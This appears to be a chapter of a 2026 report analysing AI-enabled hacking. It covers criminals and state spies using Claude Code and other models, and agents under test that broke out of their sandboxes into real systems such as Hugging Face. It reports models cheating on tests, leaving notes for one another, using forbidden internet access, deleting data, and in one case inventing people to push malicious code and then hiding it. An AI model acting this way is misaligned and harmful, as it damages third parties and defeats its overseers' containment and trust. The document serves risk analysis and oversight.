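A week later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and wanted developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men wanted AI laboratories to agree on these limits.

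Perplexity is a single number that a developer can measure before it knows what a model can do. But it would be a poor guide to a model like Astra, which also learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems and use tools. Two models could predict text equally well and differ greatly in their ability to hack. Developers would also have to test on the same hidden text, since a model trained on that text would score artificially well.

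In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) dismissed it as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He has a point, because the limits can move and "sufficient" is as vague here as in the Preparedness Framework. Unlike the framework, though, an agreement could give OpenAI's competitors a reason to object if its safeguards looked weak. The limits could also work like the conditional promises described earlier if the companies let one another, or an outside inspector, check unreleased models.

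## Hacking with publicly available models, 2025–2026

Criminals and spies have been using public AI models to break into real organisations since at least 2025. There is good evidence that AI makes some attacks cheaper and faster, but the evidence that it has increased the total damage from hacking is still weak. Discussions of these attacks often confuse these three claims.

### Extortion with Claude Code

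Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which a model writes and runs code to carry out tasks the user describes in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how a criminal used it to steal data and blackmail the owners. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

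Claude helped at every stage. It searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal get into networks, and sorted through the stolen data, which included bank details, patients' records and restricted defence documents. It then analysed the victims' finances to set the ransoms and wrote a separate note for each victim. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more. Anthropic gave no figure for ransoms paid, so the cost to the victims is unknown.

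Anthropic did not explain what first alerted it. It banned the accounts, passed technical details to partners, and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity, which suggests that its existing safeguards detected it poorly. The criminal had told Claude that the work was authorised security testing.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic named no victims and published only simulations of the original messages and ransom notes. It also qualified the figure of 17 with the word "potentially".

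### Espionage with little supervision

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the attacks succeeded. In one of them, Claude searched a technology company's databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. Nobody has published an estimate of the damage, and the value of stolen secrets is hard to estimate.

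Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, Claude carried out several operations a second, much faster than a person could have directed them one by one.

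If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to build the system that coordinated many copies of Claude and check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The AI Incident Database, which collects press coverage of harm involving AI, lists one article with the words "still required a ton of human work" in its headline about the campaign.

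Anthropic again named no victims, though it says it notified the authorities and, where appropriate, the organisations affected. Its public report includes no technical traces that other defenders could search for in their own systems, and does not explain how the company linked the group to the Chinese government. An AI company has some interest in making its model sound formidable, though it gains little from admitting that spies fooled it. In August Anthropic had stressed that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions in the earlier extortion case, but in the November report it wrote that people had been "very much in the loop".

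The spies, like the extortionist, claimed to be doing legitimate security work. Many of their requests looked harmless on their own, but the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them.

In its report, Anthropic defended continuing to release models that people can misuse in this way. It said that the same abilities are crucial for defence, and that its investigators had relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence. As with Astra, this supports giving defenders access more than releasing models publicly. A stronger argument for public release is that the spies mostly exploited the model's general skill at programming and using software tools, which Anthropic could hardly have kept from attackers without also keeping it from ordinary programmers.

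### What the counts show

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is the widest public record of such cases. It lists reported attacks in which someone used AI or is credibly suspected of using it, and had 289 entries by 17 November 2026.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
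| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The AI ran on its own in 25 of the 92 attacks in the third column and was partly autonomous in the other 67. In the remaining 197 entries it only assisted a person, and some of these are closer to fraud than to hacking. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces.

The site grades each entry by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI. It counts 146 as confirmed, meaning that the AI developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator said so and had direct evidence, such as the developer's logs. Another 110 are "strong", meaning that a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The other 33 are only suspected. The grades do not measure whether AI affected the outcome. Only 57 entries draw on reports from two or more independent publishers.

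The site *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) says it has certainly missed some incidents and got others wrong. Some cases are also disputed. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) classifies a reported data theft carried out with Claude's help as a real incident, although the Mexican authorities denied it.

Better reporting could account for much of the rise. An attack is counted only if somebody detects it, connects it to AI and publishes a report. If reports continue at the pace seen up to mid-November, 2026 will end with about 200, two and a half times the total for 2025. If there were 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in each year, and the share made public rose from 8 to 20 percent, the number of reports would still rise from 80 to 200.

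The share probably did rise. AI developers now publish regular reports on misuse, investigators look for signs of AI, and journalists are keen to write about it. Miessler built the site in autumn 2026, when older and more obscure reports would have been harder to find. But many attacks from late 2026 have presumably not become public yet, which makes that year's count too low.

Better reporting explains the increase in the table's last column less well, because better reporting of every kind of AI-assisted attack would have left the share in which AI did the attacking about the same. Autonomous attacks do make better news stories, so selective reporting may still explain some of the increase. But models also became far better at hacking over these years, as the tests described in earlier sections show. Autonomous attacks have probably become much more common, though nobody can say by how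 much.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated 33 percent of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of that year and 56 percent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Their ratings measure how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 69 percent used Claude to help develop malicious software or other tools, and only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

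Other figures suggest the same but are hard to interpret. The security company CrowdStrike said AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gives the most striking figure, but a "link" to AI could mean anything from an email written by a chatbot to a model that ran the whole attack.

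### Cheaper and faster attacks

The best evidence on cost comes from a campaign that began on 25 September 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, scanned the internet for exposed copies of a free AI tool popular with hackers. He found about two dozen being used maliciously and could watch what their owners were doing. One Chinese-speaking hacker had given AI agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions and had them attack online shops and company websites. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the agents tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks and broke into the sites of more than 100 companies.

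Fagerland estimated that the hacker had spent about $5,000 on AI, or roughly $50 per successful break-in, including the cost of failed attempts. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to work that long on each of 100 websites. This comparison is rough because a skilled person might need fewer hours per site and would probably have given up on the difficult ones. Still, few criminals could hire an expert for a year for $5,000. Reuters itself reviewed the hacker's activity and identified the victims, several of which confirmed a break-in. This account therefore has better outside support than either of Anthropic's 2025 accounts.

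Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reports that its analysts found an exposed server on which AI agents were turning newly published software fixes into working attacks and launching them with no person involved. Google said it had not seen this before. The server also held data stolen from victims, and its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the FBI had warned three days earlier that attackers had been using one free AI tool against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August.

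In September 2026, Anthropic reported that suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters had gone from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they collected more than 2,100 login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it warned that they were not typical.

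Nobody can calculate how much AI helped in these cases, because there is no comparison group. Skilled thieves also moved quickly before AI. But the cost and number of attacks in the September campaign would be hard to explain without AI, and independent researchers saw the agents operating.

AI has mostly sped up familiar kinds of attack. Google found that attackers were still relying on stolen passwords and unpatched software, and THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports the same conclusion from research released around a large security conference in August. The usual precautions therefore still work if people apply them quickly enough. The AI tools also tend to be noisy, which makes them easier to detect, and many AI-written exploits do not work. Some attackers gain more than others. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study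 of how criminals use AI, found that sophistication varied widely depending on what the users already knew.

Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. The increase may partly reflect attackers' use of AI, but the count includes attacks without AI, and a single month may be exceptional. VulnCheck found that attackers rarely used flaws discovered with AI, but its finding covers only the first half of 2026, so the two results do not conflict.

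### Total losses

The number of break-ins is a poor measure of the damage. Deere, a farm equipment maker hit in the September campaign, said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, said the hacker had accessed a separate site that held only product support information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took from the 100 companies.

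Other attacks clearly did hurt people. Criminals using AI agents broke into 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records, according to a Claims Journal article on findings by the security firm Gambit. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an October attack on the coding platform OpenCode affected 1.4 percent of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

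Complaints that involved AI accounted for about 4 percent of the losses from online crime that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Total reported losses were about $20.9 billion, according to TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026), up 26 percent, or about $4.3 billion, from 2024 (Knutsson, *Cybercrime losses near $21B*, 2026). The FBI recorded 22,364 complaints that involved AI, with losses of nearly $893 million (Stone, *Crypto Scam Statistics 2026*, 2026). Most of these losses had little to do with hacking, since *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (Chowdhury, 2026) attributes about 70 percent of them to investment fraud.

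Even if AI had caused all $893 million in losses, and there had been no such losses the year before, AI would explain only about a fifth of the increase. The true share could be larger, because victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. But most online crime goes unreported, as TechSpot notes, so part of the overall increase may come from more people filing complaints.

These figures also end in 2025, before most of the autonomous attacks in the dataset. No insurer appears to have published a total for losses from AI-assisted hacking in 2026. Claims Journal ran a headline that October saying cyber insurance prices were falling while risks were rising. Falling prices are weak evidence against a surge in claims, since insurers also cut prices to compete and may be slow to react to new risks.

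To show that AI has raised total damage, researchers would need to know what criminals would have done without it. Some people who now use AI agents already stole data by hand, and may be robbing much the same victims with less effort. Researchers could check whether losses grow faster in the kinds of crime where AI helps most, such as mass attacks on websites, than in those where it helps little, such as theft by employees. Developers have described the worst damage as still to come. In August 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 people who signed a letter about a "limited window" for strengthening defences (CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026)).

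### Which models the attackers used

The dataset names a model in only 119 of its 289 entries. The better-documented cases suggest that attackers use whichever model is convenient. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered one attacker's logs and found that the attacker had relied mainly on DeepSeek and used Claude Code only to test connections.

| Attack | Model | Was it the strongest public model? |
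|---|---|---|
| Extortion and espionage, 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | Possibly; Anthropic did not name the version |
| Anthropic's hacking cases, December 2025 to August 2026 | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Opus was Anthropic's strongest public line until June 2026 |
| More than 100 companies, autumn 2026 | DeepSeek and Claude Code | DeepSeek was not; the Claude version is unknown |
| The campaign studied by Unit 42 | Mainly DeepSeek | No |
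| The server found by Google | Several leading models and some run locally | Possibly for some of the work |

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable 5 or the Mythos models, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards probably did help, but the finding is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months covered and the public never had access to the Mythos models. Fable 5's higher price may also have deterred some criminals, and some misuse may have gone undetected. GPT-6 Astra does not appear in any of the accounts in the table either, but most of these attacks took place before its release.

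For much of this period, criminals did not need the strongest model. If a hacker can break into 100 companies for $5,000 using DeepSeek and a coding tool, stricter classifiers on Fable 5 or Astra will not stop that kind of attack. Those classifiers could still prevent attacks that weaker models can't carry out, such as those on well-defended browsers and operating systems, until downloadable models catch up.

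Safeguards on the ordinary Claude models gave only partial protection. In both 2025 campaigns, a false story was enough to get Claude's help, and Anthropic stopped the attackers only after they had broken into real organisations. Account bans have limits too. One ShinyHunters affiliate attacked other organisations for about three weeks with an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the requests would have seemed to come from a legitimate customer.

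Even so, Anthropic could find these campaigns because the models ran on its computers. Fagerland, Google and Unit 42 found theirs because the attackers had left their own systems exposed. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a well-secured machine would probably escape both kinds of discovery.

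## Break-ins by models under test, 2026

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without any criminal or spy directing them. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills, and the agents attacked real systems to find the test answers. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI disclosed similar incidents. Developers had not publicly released most of the models involved.

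### The Hugging Face break-in

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale that week, played a smaller part. Both ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure their full capabilities.

Each of the test's 898 tasks required an agent to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that were stuck found ways to reach the internet and leave notes for one another, and began searching other companies' systems for solutions. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one the models had solved.

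The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and collected login details. They also used four accounts on other services (OpenAI, 2026) and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it.

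Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, although in late May one of its teams had seen agents exchanging notes and using forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing, so they repaired the system and let the tests resume.

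OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed both the models and its own controls. The models had cheated, persisted with apparently impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another, although some agents refused to take part and one objected to a plan to email a real person. OpenAI had not used its usual monitoring in these tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Both findings come from OpenAI itself, and it had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

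Safeguards on public models hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. Its staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used the downloadable GLM-5.2 instead. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Like the earlier arguments about defenders, his argument supports vetted access more than public release. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face vetted access.

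### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August, among records its first search had missed.

All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

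| Model | Status | What it did to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unreleased at the time (January) | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Public model, in a type of test that Anthropic runs before release | Attacked a real company with the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Restricted | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
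| Internal research model | Unreleased | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped |

The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a fault in the models, which had been told that everything was simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the targets were real. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

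The new explanation is better supported. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's decision to stop had also reassured Anthropic, but in most reruns that model carried on. Closing the open connection would not be enough, because the models' judgement was also at fault and they might do similar things in other settings.

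Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the result is hard to apply to real systems.

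Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing, and pointed out that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. It is correct that the tests told the models to attack something, but nobody had told them to attack these companies. Marketing also seems an unlikely motive, because Anthropic was admitting that its safety checks had failed.

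### AISI, Meta and Google

AISI's case differed because its staff had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a restricted model, took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public by then but was tested without its classifiers, took the other two in a single run.

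In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier messages to look harmless. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut the tests down within an hour. It found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

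Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. That figure may overstate how often it would misbehave independently, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Errors in the set-up also made some runs look impossible to complete, though the model misbehaved even in some runs where it had what it needed.

Anthropic first said the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to test such agents safely (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by October the company had found severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic had found no attempt to hide anything in its own four incidents.

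Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was still developing had hacked a third party's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Ted Lieu's office, says Meta attributed the hack to a configuration mistake by an independent testing company. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests. In September, The Indian Express put the number of companies at three.

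### Pauses and new rules

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited the hacking abilities of Astra, which had not been involved in the incident.

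Anthropic's response was less public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic thought its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revealed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and had also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models.

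Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal their systems by default, check that every task is solvable, monitor runs as they happen and state clearly what the model must not touch. It also trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a reward, to test whether such training makes models reckless. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Flawed training is therefore a plausible cause of the real incidents, though Anthropic does not think it was the only one.

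OpenAI's stronger controls failed within weeks. On 20 September an internal research model in training reached a public chatbot service through a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a "kill switch" also failed. The pause ended on 1 October.

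OpenAI announced the wider pause just after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. The Commission said they had accessed nothing confidential (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Transluce, an AI evaluation group, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

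### Does the danger begin before release?

AISI concluded that capable agents in research settings can cause harm, as can people who misuse public models. OpenAI likewise wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. On this view, withholding a model from the public offers less protection than people assumed.

The Hugging Face case is the best evidence for this, since OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage. A withheld model may be more dangerous per session than a public one, because testers remove the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Most of these agents got out through technical faults or connections that people had left open, unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's box games, which had to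 persuade a person to let it out.

However, these incidents do not make release safer. If releasing a model adds 4 units of expected harm, withholding it prevents those 4 units whether development causes 1 unit or 4. Only the share of total harm prevented changes, from 80 percent to 50 percent. The incidents are therefore a strong argument for better containment, but they do little to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the danger exists anyway.

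The opposing view is that a few contained failures in tests are weak evidence about the effects of giving millions of people the same abilities. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar saw the Hugging Face break-in as more about containment than about a new kind of attacker. He thought long-established security basics still decided the outcome. His view fits the Anthropic cases well, since Claude mostly used weak passwords and other simple openings, but it fits the Hugging Face break-in less well because OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws.

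Calling these incidents "contained" also overstates the developers' control over them. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the July intrusion, and Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August. Other developers may have similar cases in records they have not searched.

Rates of misbehaviour in tests are hard to apply to public use. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12. AISI's rate was higher partly because all of its runs had internet access, whereas many of Anthropic's probably did not. Both figures probably overstate how often a public model would do this unprompted, because ordinary customers rarely ask a model to break into a computer and public models have more safeguards. Neither figure covers people who would deliberately use a model to attack someone.

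Even tests designed around these incidents may not predict behaviour well. In a simulation OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public safeguards, targeted off-limits systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. But Astra attacked outside targets in AISI's simulation, described earlier.

Public models have so far done more known damage than models under test. The test incidents affected roughly ten organisations, plus the owners of some accounts and of the systems that installed Mythos 5's package. The autumn campaign described in the last section alone hit more than 100 companies. But only a few developers and testers ran unreleased models, while millions of people use public ones, so the harm per user was far higher in the tests. A single escape by one of the most capable unreleased models could also do more damage than most criminals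 can with a public model.

Two members of the US Congress cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would let the government order developers to shut down their most powerful models. It would require developers to report serious incidents only if these happened outside structured testing. OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in under that rule, because it happened during such testing.

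Restricted access carries some of both risks. Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, much as the testers did, but they use it on their own systems and for real work. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing safety rules for the partners.
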